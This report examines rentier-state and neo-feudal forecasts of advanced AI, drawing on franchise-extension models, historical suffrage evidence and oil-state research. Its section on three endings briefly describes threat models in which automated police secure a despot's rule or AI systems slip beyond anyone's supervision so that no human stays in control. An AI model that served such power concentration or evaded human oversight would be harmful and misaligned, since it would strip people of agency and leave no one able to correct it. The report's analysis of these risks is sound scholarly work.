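# Rentier-state and neo-feudal outcomes of advanced AI

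## The claim and the terms it uses

Rentier-state and neo-feudal accounts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions about who would hold power once machines can do most of the work that people now do. The economists, political theorists and AI researchers who make these predictions argue that rulers and employers tolerate things like wage demands and elections partly because they need ordinary people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. If AI ended that need, a small group that controlled the machines could live on the income from them, roughly as some ruling families live on oil, and most people would have little left to bargain with. The term "rentier" comes from the comparison with oil states, and "neo-feudal" comes from a comparison with medieval Europe. These are different kinds of society, but writers often switch between the two comparisons.

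### Where the argument comes from

The argument in its present form is only a few years old. In September 2023, part three of the economist Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, sketched a "techno-feudalist timeline" in which slow governments lose one function after another to private companies. Several related works later appeared within about five weeks of each other. Rudolf Laine's *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, published on 28 December 2024, argued that AI able to replace labour would give society less reason to care about people and would entrench whoever already held power. In January 2025 Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* took up this argument, compared AI with oil, and called the loss of incentive the "intelligence curse". Drago later recalled on the Limitless Podcast that he and Laine worked in the same building and had each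 thought of part of the idea separately, around the time when OpenAI announced its o3 model and human-level AI began to look five years away. Two other works also appeared in January 2025. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) is a working paper by an Oxford economist, and the essay *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without anyone seizing power.

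These authors differ widely on how likely these outcomes are. Drago calls them the default. He puts the chance of human-level AI within twenty years at over 90 per cent, and expects society to be stuck with the result one to five years after AI outperforms people at most economic activity. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, improbable but bad enough to plan for.

By 2026 a cruder version had become first a joke and then an anxiety in San Francisco. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay first published in the New York Times, describes the belief that people have a few years to build wealth before AI and robots freeze everyone in their current class. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* recalls that in the 1980s writers applied "underclass" to people who lived on welfare though able to work, so the word implied bad conduct.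 In the new usage, people fall into the underclass because machines can do their work more cheaply, not because they behaved badly.

Sun found the belief among engineers, investors and founders across the political spectrum, who were gloomier in private than on the record. Their pessimism is good evidence of the industry's mood but only weakly supports the prediction itself, and Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect the scenario. Some in the industry reject it. *AI's permanent underclass problem* (2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen predicting a jobs boom and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long run. Both men have a stake in the public believing this. Sun also notes that Altman wrote in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. In *The only Permanent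 Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, the software writer known as swyx disputes the word "permanent" but concedes that the pay gaps behind the joke are real, with some researchers at Meta earning $500,000 a year and others more than $25 million.

### The argument in seven steps

Assembled from these sources, the argument runs like this:

1. AI replaces labour. Firms and governments use AI wherever it is better or cheaper than a person. Drago imagines an AI agent that does an office analyst's work in 2030 for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the analyst costs. A company that keeps its analysts out of loyalty loses to one that does not.
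2. Income flows to the owners of AI. Wages shrink, and the money goes to whoever owns the models, chips, data centres and power supply. Carvalho expects unusual concentration, because a few companies could sell the same general-purpose input to almost every industry on earth.
3. The state no longer needs taxpayers. It can fund itself from AI profits, and so, as *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) puts the worry, it loses its incentive to look after citizens. Rich countries are a long way from this: by Drago's figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy states, in 2022.
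4. Force no longer needs soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator with an army and police of drones and robots, built to obey and able to put down any uprising.
5. The few buy support from a protected class. Political scientists call the people whose backing a ruler must keep the winning coalition. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window* predicts that AI will shrink that group and that politics will then favour the smaller circle at everyone else's expense. Its members hold licences, shares or posts that the rulers uphold.
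6. The majority loses practical agency, meaning the real ability to change one's own position or a collective decision. People may keep every formal right they have now.
7. The nation state weakens or becomes a shell. Companies take over its functions, or its offices and elections carry on while others decide. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, the researcher Rose Hadshar sketches a United States where candidates compete to offer voters the nicest material benefits while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment.

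One can accept some of these steps and reject others. If each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all seven happening is about 21 per cent (0.8 to the power of 7). This slightly understates the chance of the outcome, since most people could lose their say without step 7, and a government with fully automated police might skip step 5. Still, it shows that a story can be convincing at each step and less likely than not overall.

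The steps also partly conflict with each other. If AI does all the work and machines do all the policing, it is hard to see whose support the rulers would still need to buy. A protected middle tier makes sense if automation stays incomplete, if several rulers compete for followers, or if its privileges already existed and nobody has bothered to remove them. These are three rather different societies, and the middle tier has bargaining power only in the first two, where it could gain something by threatening to withhold its work or obedience.

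### What the words mean

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work that people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Many authors use looser definitions. Drago defines it as a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", and Carvalho as models that match any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which leaves out plumbing and most of nursing. The difference between "most" and "nearly all" matters because if AI can do only four fifths of jobs, the workers who do the rest can't be replaced and can still go on strike. Cost matters too, because a robot that does a job for ten times the wage displaces nobody.

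In economics, rent is income from controlling something scarce or legally protected, beyond what it cost to bring that thing into use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal return for the investors, and sells for $70, then $60 of the price is rent. A rentier is a person, firm or group that lives mainly on rents. A rentier state funds itself mainly from rents, classically by selling oil abroad, rather than by taxing its people's work.

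AI companies might not earn rents in this strict sense. If many firms sold equally good AI, competition would push prices down towards costs and leave the owners an ordinary return on their capital. Carvalho grants that his case for extreme economic concentration depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading models. The comparison with oil mainly supports his other claim, that elites would stop depending on the population, and this claim does not require catching up to be hard. A government funded by data centres can do without workers' taxes even if the data centres earn only a normal profit.

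A nation state governs a territory in the name of a people who regard themselves as one nation. In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use violence only as far as the state permits. Under this definition, a company that flies armed drones under government licence is a contractor, but it becomes a rival to the state when it decides for itself whom to use them on and people accept its right to do so.

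Feudalism usually refers to the arrangement in medieval Europe in which lords held land from a superior in return for loyalty and armed service, and judged and taxed the peasants who worked it. Neo-feudalism, then, is a modern order in which private parties hold power over public functions, people have unequal legal standing and ranks are fixed, so great inequality alone would not qualify.

### The three tiers

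The people at the top of the predicted society can direct the models, the power stations and the automated forces. They might include a president whose police are machines, or a founder with a controlling vote in an AI company. The protected class below them includes doctors whose signatures the law still requires, families with large blocks of AI shares, and officials or advisers whom someone powerful likes to have around. Hammond's scenario has something close to this by the early 2030s, when many of the remaining office jobs depend on personal relationships, other sources of rent and often open patronage.

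Everyone else makes up the bottom tier. Its members need not be poor. A typical one might have a flat, a monthly allowance, excellent medical advice and a vote, but no way to make the people who pay the allowance raise it. The largest difference from older hierarchies is that the people at the bottom would no longer do the work. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), which deals with poorer countries, calls this a move from exploitation to exclusion. It predicts a divide within countries as well as between them, since well-connected elites in the Global South would stay inside the AI economy.

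The most explicit version of the claim is in Jain (2026), *A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation and AI-Driven Economic Concentration*, a preprint posted in April. It divides the population of the mid-2030s into "infrastructure owners" (about 1 per cent), a "cognitive bourgeoisie" (about 5 per cent) and a "subsidized majority" (the remaining 94 per cent or so). These shares are assumptions. Jain calls the model stylized and estimates none of them from data. The closest source for the 5 per cent is a 2012 study of 633,263 people by the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis, in which the top 5 per cent produced 26 per cent of all output. The other 95 per cent produced 74 per cent, so the study gives no reason to think that an economy could do without them. Support for that idea has to come from the forecast about AI.

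The top figure is also odd, because the power Jain describes belongs to a tiny number of owners. One per cent of Americans is more than three million people, most of whom control at most a business or a share portfolio.

A more serious difficulty is that Jain's middle tier conflicts with the model's assumption that AI performs any cognitive task better than any human. The tier consists of unusually driven and original people, whom the owners keep on because they need new ideas and a sense of direction. These people live by their talent and hold no special privileges, so they are not a protected class in the sense used above. If the assumption about AI is right, the researchers and founders among them are as dispensable as the clerks. If the owners do need them, AI has not replaced labour, and at least one group of workers still has bargaining power. Jain answers that they would not want to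 bargain because they would be well paid, respected and free to pursue their obsessions. That may well be true of many of them, but it is a guess about motives.

The model is stronger against the old objection that owners need customers and so must ensure that most people have money to spend. Jain replies that the top 6 per cent could sustain demand by spending five to ten times as much as now, and cites figures attributing about half of all American consumer spending to the top tenth of earners. The arithmetic is sound. On those figures, if richer people spend at least as much as those just below them, the top 6 per cent account for at least 30 per cent of spending, and five times that is at least one and a half times today's total. It is harder to say whether a few million households could find that much to buy.

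### Three different endings

Step 7 conceals a fork, and behind it lies a further possibility that does away with the rulers altogether.

One possible outcome is a despotic rentier state, in which a single government, or a government fused with its AI companies, takes the income and controls the machines. Jain offers present-day China as the nearest model. The state's monopoly of force, in Weber's sense, becomes stronger than ever, but it is no longer a nation state, because its survival no longer depends on the people in whose name it governs. Predicting this outcome is therefore inconsistent with predicting that the state will wither.

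Another is a patchwork of private lordships, in which companies or very rich individuals provide security, settle disputes and set the rules on their own territory, while national governments shrink or don't intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as distinct patterns with much the same result, since individuals lose agency either way. That seems too simple, because people living under one of many lords at least have somewhere else to go, and Hammond emphasizes the freedom to move, quit or leave. But a right to leave is worth little if no other lord wants to take people in, and lords who have robots to do the work don't need tenants.

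In the remaining case, no human stays in control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the debate mostly concerns power passing to a small group of people, when it could pass to AI systems whose work is too fast and complex for anyone to supervise. Both the rentier state and the lordships assume that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay that maps the routes to rule by a few, states this assumption openly and acknowledges that it is a strong one. If it is false, the oligarchs have no more control than anyone else, perhaps after some years of believing they were in charge.

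Treating the three outcomes as one is harmful in practice because a remedy for one can make another more likely. AI that always obeys its operator would help keep humans in control, but it would also give a would-be despot a police force that never refuses an order. A government strong enough to break up the private lordships would need its own automated force, and whoever commanded that force could become a despot.

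## Why rulers have had to share power and wealth

The seven-step argument depends on the historical claim that elites needed ordinary people and so gave them votes, schools and pensions. Writers who make this claim tend not to distinguish elites' need for ordinary people from their fear of them. People who are needed can hold out for something in return. Elites also fear ordinary people because a large enough crowd can take what the rich own.

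Carvalho relies on both fear and need. In his account, industrial countries built welfare states because they feared socialist revolution. He predicts that AI and robots will end elites' need for workers by breaking the mutual dependence of capital, skills and labour, which will give elites reason to unwind reforms like public education. But elites can still fear people they no longer need. The best-known formal theory of why elites gave up power is almost entirely about fear, and in that theory people who lose their wages become more dangerous.

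### Why a promise was not enough

In 1832, 1867 and 1884, a British parliament of rich men extended the vote to progressively poorer men, who were likely to tax the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite did this to avoid a revolution. In their account, conceding less would not have worked, because nobody would have believed the elite's promises.

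Their model has a rich elite, which starts out in power, and a poor majority. Each period, which one can think of as a year, has the same sequence:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. With probability q they are, for instance because a slump or a lost war has brought people onto the streets. Otherwise a revolt would gain them nothing.
2. The elite either extends the vote for good, or keeps power and decides how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor.
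3. The poor revolt or stay at home. A revolt always succeeds. It destroys part of the country's capital, and the poor share the rest from then on.

The elite will pay only while it fears revolt. The poor can foresee this, so they discount its offer, and they discount it more heavily the less often they expect to be able to revolt. If people value next year's money at a fraction β of this year's, and q is the chance that the poor can revolt in any future year, an offer that the elite honours only when they can revolt is worth 1 − β(1 − q) times as much as the same transfer every year. With an illustrative β of 0.95, the poor value the offer at 24 per cent of a permanent transfer if they can revolt in one year out of five, and at 81 per cent if they can revolt in four years out of five.

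If 24 per cent is too little to prevent a revolt, the elite has to make a concession that it can't reverse. Extending the vote is such a concession, because most voters are poor and will set taxes in their own interest every year, whether or not a revolt is likely. This costs the elite more than occasional transfers would, but less than a revolution.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a permanently strong labour movement makes the elite less likely to extend the vote, because workers who always pose a threat can trust the elite to keep paying them. They think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Chancellor Bismarck gave German workers social insurance, but full democracy came only with military defeat and near-revolution in 1918 and 1919. Britain and France had weaker socialist movements and extended the vote sooner.

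The solution works only if the vote is hard to withdraw, and the model assumes that it can't be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once they have voting rights and parties of their own. That is plausible but not always true. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup the year after. If excluding people is hard largely because of what they might do in response, then a population that could never again threaten anyone would have a much weaker guarantee.

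### What automation does to the bargain

A simplified version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model illustrates what AI might change. It covers a single period and gives revolts a probability p of success, whereas in their model revolts always succeed. Let Y be the country's output, m the share of it that a revolt would destroy, and L what workers earn if they don't revolt. Workers get nothing from a failed revolt, so revolting is worth p(1 − m)Y to them. To prevent a revolt, the elite must add a transfer T large enough that L + T is at least p(1 − m)Y.

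| Case | Y | L | m | p | Value of revolt | Transfer T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 48 | 8 |
| Machines replace labour | 300 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 144 | 129 |
| Machines replace labour and force | 300 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 9 | 0 |

In the middle row, workers have lost most of their wages, and the elite has to transfer sixteen times as much to them as before. Part of the increase comes from the larger prize. But even if output had stayed at 100, the fall in wages alone would have raised T from 8 to 33, because workers would have had less to lose. The elite can afford the transfer of 129, since it still keeps 156, three times the 52 it kept before automation.

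The first two steps of the argument, in which AI replaces labour and the income goes to the AI's owners, would by themselves increase the pressure to redistribute. The majority would become powerless only if force were also automated and highly effective. Before automation, the elite could stop redistributing once the chance of a successful revolt fell below about 67 per cent. After automation, that chance has to fall below about 8 per cent, because rebels would have much more to seize.

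The other way to bring T to zero is to make the owners' assets worthless to whoever seizes them. If the owners could lock or wipe their data centres as they left, so that m was 0.95, a revolt would be worth only 12 even with an 80 per cent chance of success, and T would be 0 without any robot police. This is easier to imagine with software than with the farmland that nineteenth-century landlords feared losing.

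The example's least realistic feature is that it treats p as independent of whether anyone needs the workers. People who run the railways and power stations can stop them, and a government facing a general strike is easier to bring down. Sweden's suffrage reform of 1909, for example, followed a demonstration strike. Automating labour would therefore lower p somewhat even while soldiers and police remained human. It is hard to say how far, but in the example p would have to drop from 80 per cent to about 13 per cent just to bring the transfer back to 8.

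The calculation also leaves out the punishment of failed rebels and the temptation to let others take the risk, both of which would reduce what the elite has to pay in every row. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the second problem by assuming that the winners can deny a share to anyone who did not join the revolt.

### Whether fear extended the vote

There is plenty of testimony that fear of unrest led rulers to extend the vote. The British reform bill of 1831 followed two decades that included the Luddite riots and the Peterloo massacre. Introducing it, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the next extension, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. But a minister trying to get a bill past reluctant landowners had good reason to exaggerate the danger, so speeches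 like Grey's can't settle whether fear drove the reforms.

A statistical test is difficult because no revolution occurs when the threat of one works. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, addressed this by looking at revolutions in other countries. When Paris rose, both the radicals in Copenhagen and the Danish king learned that a revolution could succeed, which raised everyone's estimate of p in the example above. Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, excluding coups and civil wars, and used the 16 most important for their main estimates. An event qualified only if at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more.

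In their main test, Aidt and Jensen track the share of men who could vote (of all adults, once women could vote) in twelve Western European countries. They control for permanent differences between countries, shocks common to all of them, income, schooling, urbanisation and war. Each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in that share. They also report a long-run effect of around 30 points, but in their equation this requires the extra threat to recur every year, because the effect of a single event fades.

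They then looked at the timing of major reforms and found that one more revolution abroad raised the odds of reform that year by 75 per cent. Because reforms were rare, the absolute increase was small. A country with a 3 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year would have had a chance of about 5 per cent. The relationship was weaker but still present when they widened the test to 21 countries, including much of southern and eastern Europe.

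Several pieces of evidence count against the obvious objection to Aidt and Jensen's study, that liberal feeling sweeping the continent caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries than on distant ones. The order of events also fits, since Paris rose on 22 February 1848 and the governments of Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Belgium had all announced concessions by 29 March. Aidt and Jensen calculate that hidden factors would have to matter between 2.5 and 5.9 times as much as all the factors in their equation to explain the whole result. They are less sure how fear of revolution led to reform. Reformers inside the elite may have used foreign revolutions to bully their colleagues, in which case the threat was partly a debating tactic.

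Aidt and Jensen also found that revolutions abroad did less to widen the vote where inequality was higher, which is bad news for anyone who expects the middle row of the table to come true. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. They estimate that the effect vanishes at a Gini of about 0.53, within the range of 0.47 to 0.56 that they observed. The data are thin, and Acemoglu and Robinson had expected inequality to have the opposite effect by making revolt more attractive. But the elite in their model could not choose repression. In Aidt and Jensen's model it can, and it extends the vote only if repression would cost more than its total future losses under democracy.

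AI would shift both sides of that comparison against the majority. It would raise what the owners stand to lose in a democracy, and it could make repression cheaper. The rows of the table are not independent, because owners who face a bill of 129 have a strong reason to pay for whatever lowers p.

The European pattern seems to hold more widely. In *Conquered or Granted?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski used worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions and concluded that poorer classes gained the vote in response to revolutionary threats. Women mostly gained it because politicians expected to benefit at elections.

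All this evidence is about why elites granted rights, whereas the AI argument is about whether they would take them back or let them become meaningless. People in Britain and Sweden have kept the vote through generations without a serious threat of revolution. Such institutions may last by themselves once people are used to them, or they may have lasted because workers, taxpayers and recruits remained indispensable. We can't tell from history which explanation is right, because no modern democracy has yet stopped needing most of its people.

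### Other reasons to share

An elite might also extend the vote without being threatened. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that this can happen because elites are divided. When few people can vote, politicians win by giving jobs and favours to the voters most likely to switch sides, and the rest of the elite pays for it. More voters make this unaffordable. A politician with £1,000 to give away can offer 100 voters £10 each, but 10,000 voters only 10p each. A sewer worth £5 to every resident is still worth that much to each of them when more people can vote. Once more than half the elite would rather have the sewer, they will vote to enlarge the electorate.

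Nineteenth-century Britain needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. By 1890, after reform, local government's share of public spending had risen to 41 per cent, from 17 per cent in 1790, and much of the local spending went on water, drains and paved roads. Spending on the poor fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a frightened elite was buying them off. Lizzeri and Persico nevertheless don't deny that the threat of revolution helped bring about reform, and they describe their theory as complementary to that explanation.

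Acemoglu and Robinson give figures suggesting that redistribution in Britain grew as the vote widened. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927, and the proportion of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. These figures can be reconciled with the contrary evidence by separating the reforms. The 1832 act mainly enfranchised the middle class, who gained public drainage, while large-scale redistribution came decades after working men could vote. The link is weaker elsewhere. A study by Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova (2001), cited by Przeworski, found that wider suffrage had no effect on the size of government in twelve European countries. The evidence that threats led rulers to extend the vote is stronger than the evidence that wider suffrage led to redistribution.

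Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism doesn't require workers to be dangerous, so in principle it could still operate after they lose their jobs. But it does require that the rich be affected by how the poor live, as they were when cholera spread from the East End of London to the West End and when factory owners wanted workers who could read. Carvalho imagines the opposite case, in which elites cut their ties to the masses and withdraw into isolated "palace households". Elites who lived that way would have little interest in sanitation for everyone else.

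Party competition is a more familiar version of the same idea. Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader, first opposed the 1867 extension of the vote and then passed a more radical one, supposedly to win the gratitude of the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this motive because his act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and fought over its terms.

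Moral conviction is harder to dismiss as a reason for sharing power than economists tend to suggest. Acemoglu and Robinson object that educated Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine early in the nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies about a century later. Aidt and Jensen counted how many of some 370 influential liberal and radical writers were alive in each country in each year, and found that the number had no significant effect on voting rights. But this count is a crude guide to what members of parliament believed, and ideas can take a long time to spread. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute votes for British women mainly to changed values, since the suffragettes' bombs never amounted to a threat of revolution. They add that the reform did little to shift money from rich to poor, so conviction may have the most effect where reform costs the rich least.

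Automation could make generosity more affordable for owners. In the worked example, workers had 48 before automation, including a transfer of 8 that took 13 per cent of the owners' 60. Once wages have fallen to 15, keeping workers at 48 takes 33 of the owners' 285, or 12 per cent. Owners with ordinary consciences might well pay that. The workers would then be as comfortable as before, but would depend on the owners' continued goodwill.

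Aidt and Jensen found at most weak evidence for modernisation theory, the more optimistic view that economic growth leads to democracy more or less by itself. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions and Inequality* (2025) contrasts this older view, associated with the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, with Acemoglu and Robinson's work. If the theory were right, a country made rich by AI would have little to fear. Aidt and Jensen found that income helped predict the timing of reforms, but schooling and urbanisation mostly didn't, and none of the three explained how many people had the vote.

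The remaining explanation is rivalry between states. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Astral Codex Ten's reply to Laine's essay, summarises it: national power depends on a strong economy, which needs an educated and fairly independent workforce, and such people eventually demand democracy and a share of the wealth. A government that refuses falls behind its neighbours. War may have had a similar effect through mass armies. Aidt and Jensen found that war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of people with the vote, but found no clear effect on the timing of reforms.

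AI weakens the explanation based on competition between countries more than it weakens the others. Countries would still compete, but cheap machine labour would let a government do so without an educated or independent population. Competition might even discourage governments from spending on citizens, because the money could go to chips and power stations instead. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments are still fairly likely to step in. Voters tolerate great fortunes partly because they believe that capitalism drives growth, and they may lose patience with plutocrats who no longer contribute anything. This assumes that elections still decide who governs.

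### How long a threat lasts

Even without robots, ordinary people may be able to threaten rulers only briefly. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, August 2026), a working paper, tries to explain why capitalism has survived every prediction of its end since 1848. Part of its answer, which builds on Acemoglu and Robinson, is that elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolt. The amount they redistribute can vary widely. In 2019, the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and transfers, with Ginis of 0.505 and 0.512, but afterwards their Ginis were 0.395 and 0.273. Differences in pension systems distort the figures before taxes and transfers, as Ova acknowledges, so the gap afterwards is better evidence.

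People judge their situation against what they are used to, so a sudden loss makes them willing to take risks, but this willingness fades as they adjust. Surveys of life satisfaction suggest that half of the adjustment to a change in income takes between 1.4 and 3.1 years. If a shock is eight times the smallest one that would make people revolt, its effect must halve three times before the danger passes, which takes roughly four to nine years. With one such shock per generation, people would be willing to revolt about a fifth of the time. In the earlier illustration, an unsecured promise was worth 24 per cent at that frequency.

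Ova admits that nobody has shown that rebels adjust at the same speed as survey respondents, and that the examples, including 1789 and 1917, are all successful revolutions. But if the mechanism is even roughly right, the speed of automation matters as much as its extent. AI that removed most jobs within two or three years could open such a window, while AI that took one occupation at a time over twenty years might never open one, however much workers lost in total.

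They would also have to act together. Ova argues that personalised news feeds make this harder, because people who each see a different feed can't tell how many others are angry. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Studies Ova cites found that social media increased protest in Russia and that mobile phone coverage increased it in Africa during downturns.

Ova also lists the findings that would refute the theory. One is "dial capture", in which the rich stop redistribution from responding to threats. In that case, the claim that the system persists would no longer hold, and Ova predicts upheaval, as in Russia before 1917 or Germany before 1933. That forecast assumes that a regime falls if enough people attack it, but none of the paper's ten assumptions concerns machines that could let a regime withstand a crowd of any size. With such machines, the rich could stop redistribution from responding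 to threats without facing upheaval.

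## What oil states show about governments that do not need taxpayers

Some governments have already come close to not needing their people's taxes. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Libya have all, at times, got more than half of their revenue from oil sales. They are the best available test of the third step in the argument, that a state able to fund itself from AI profits loses its reason to look after its citizens. Some oil governments have spent generously on their citizens and others have left them in poverty, but few have let their citizens choose who governs.

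### A government with its own income

Economists in the early twentieth century used the phrase "rentier state" for European states that lent money to other governments. Hossein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. He defined a rentier state as one that regularly receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Oil is the main source of such rents, but Egypt's income from ships passing through the Suez Canal also counts.

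In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book that turned this idea into a theory of politics. Beblawi added that the money must go straight to the government, and that only a few people help to earn it while the majority distribute or spend it. These conditions exclude most countries that export coffee or cotton, because farming needs many workers and the income mostly goes to private sellers. Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, which gives them less reason to demand a say in how it spends. The usual summary is that the ruler provides low taxes and free services in exchange for political quiet.

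*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil wealth might hold back democracy. An oil government can keep taxes low and spend more on patronage. It can buy up or crowd out the independent businesses and associations that might otherwise organise an opposition, and it can pay for more soldiers and police. Growth based on oil may also never produce an educated, specialised workforce whose skills give it bargaining power against elites.

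The idea that taxation leads to representation comes from the history of England and France, where kings had to negotiate for money. It may not apply elsewhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

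### The intelligence curse

In April 2025 Drago and Laine expanded the intelligence curse into a series of essays. They begin with two reasons why powerful organisations invest in people. The first is that they profit from it. A state that taxes engineers gains from having more of them, so it builds universities, roads and reliable courts. A technology company that needs programmers pays them well and does their laundry so that they are less likely to leave. The second is that people can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting.

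AI would remove the first reason, because once machines do the work, teaching a child to read would no longer raise the state's future tax receipts. The state would instead tax AI companies and the firms that supply them with land, energy and chips. Those firms would earn their money by selling to each other and to governments. Drago and Laine expect public spending to move towards whatever improves AI, partly because of the competition between countries described earlier.

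A common objection is that people will always want humans to do certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but argue that parents without wages can't pay one, and that a government which gains nothing from educated citizens has no incentive to pay one either. That is true if revenue is the only reason to build schools, but Oman built them for other reasons, as the history below shows.

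Drago and Laine also propose the mix of government revenue as a warning sign. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They argue that the curse is taking hold when the budgets of rich countries look more like these than like today's OECD average.

Anyone can check this signal every year, but Norway and Congo have almost the same figure. Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world, while nearly three quarters of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, after decades of war and misrule. The revenue mix can therefore show how exposed a population is, but not how its government will behave. Corporate tax is also a loose measure of dependence on AI, since receipts rise whenever ordinary companies staffed by people have a good year. A more direct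 measure would be an estimate of the revenue a government would lose if its people stopped working, counting income tax, payroll contributions and the sales taxes people pay out of their wages.

### Whether oil holds back democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale of democracy from 0 to 10. He compared each country's score with its fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and the year. Oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 per cent of the economy. The same reliance on other minerals lowered it by 2.1 points.

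Exports of food and other farm products did no such damage. This result best supports the AI argument, because farming also brings in money from abroad but needs many workers and gives the state less of the income.

Ross's model measures oil by fuel exports as a share of the economy, so the same oilfield appears to do more harm in a poor country than in a rich one. In the model, an oilfield that exports $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head was $800 beforehand, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. If fuel exports instead rose from nothing to 45 per cent of the economy, both countries would lose about one point, after allowing for the extra income. AI revenue on the scale that Drago and Laine expect would be a large share of any economy, so in this model being rich beforehand would not protect a country.

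The evidence on how oil has this effect is weaker. Adding taxes to the equation reduced oil's apparent effect by 17 per cent, but the effect should have mostly disappeared if oil worked mainly by making taxes unnecessary. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7 per cent, and adding military spending by 6 per cent. Ross calls this a crude test, but it suggests that the tax bargain is only a modest part of the explanation. His measure of taxes also includes taxes on company profits. A government funded by taxing AI companies would therefore count as one that taxes its people, so we can't learn from his results whether taxing companies rather than people matters.

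Scholars mainly dispute whether oil causes the lack of democracy at all. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that statistical controls cannot capture. Researchers can account for permanent differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects. When Ross tried this, in a test he reported in a footnote, oil no longer had a significant effect. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo developed the objection in full, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no tendency for natural resources to hold back democracy. They thought only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered politically.

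Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that each side was right about a different period. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Four countries did in 1949 and 49 did in 2006, so most of the two centuries of data contain little information about oil. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, and began to collect the rents themselves.

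From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. This change after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group for their 53 countries. Most of those countries became more democratic, but by less than countries without oil. Lall estimated the dataset's missing values and also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalisations.

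That reading seems the most plausible to me, though the period since 1980 is short and unusual. It includes the fall of communism, which brought democracy to many countries that happened to have little oil.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil had little visible effect on democracy while foreign companies kept the profits, but began to harm it once governments captured them. By analogy, AI profits that stay with companies would not by themselves free a government from depending on its taxpayers. Nationalising the AI companies, or taxing them heavily, could do so, even if the purpose was to share the proceeds with everyone.

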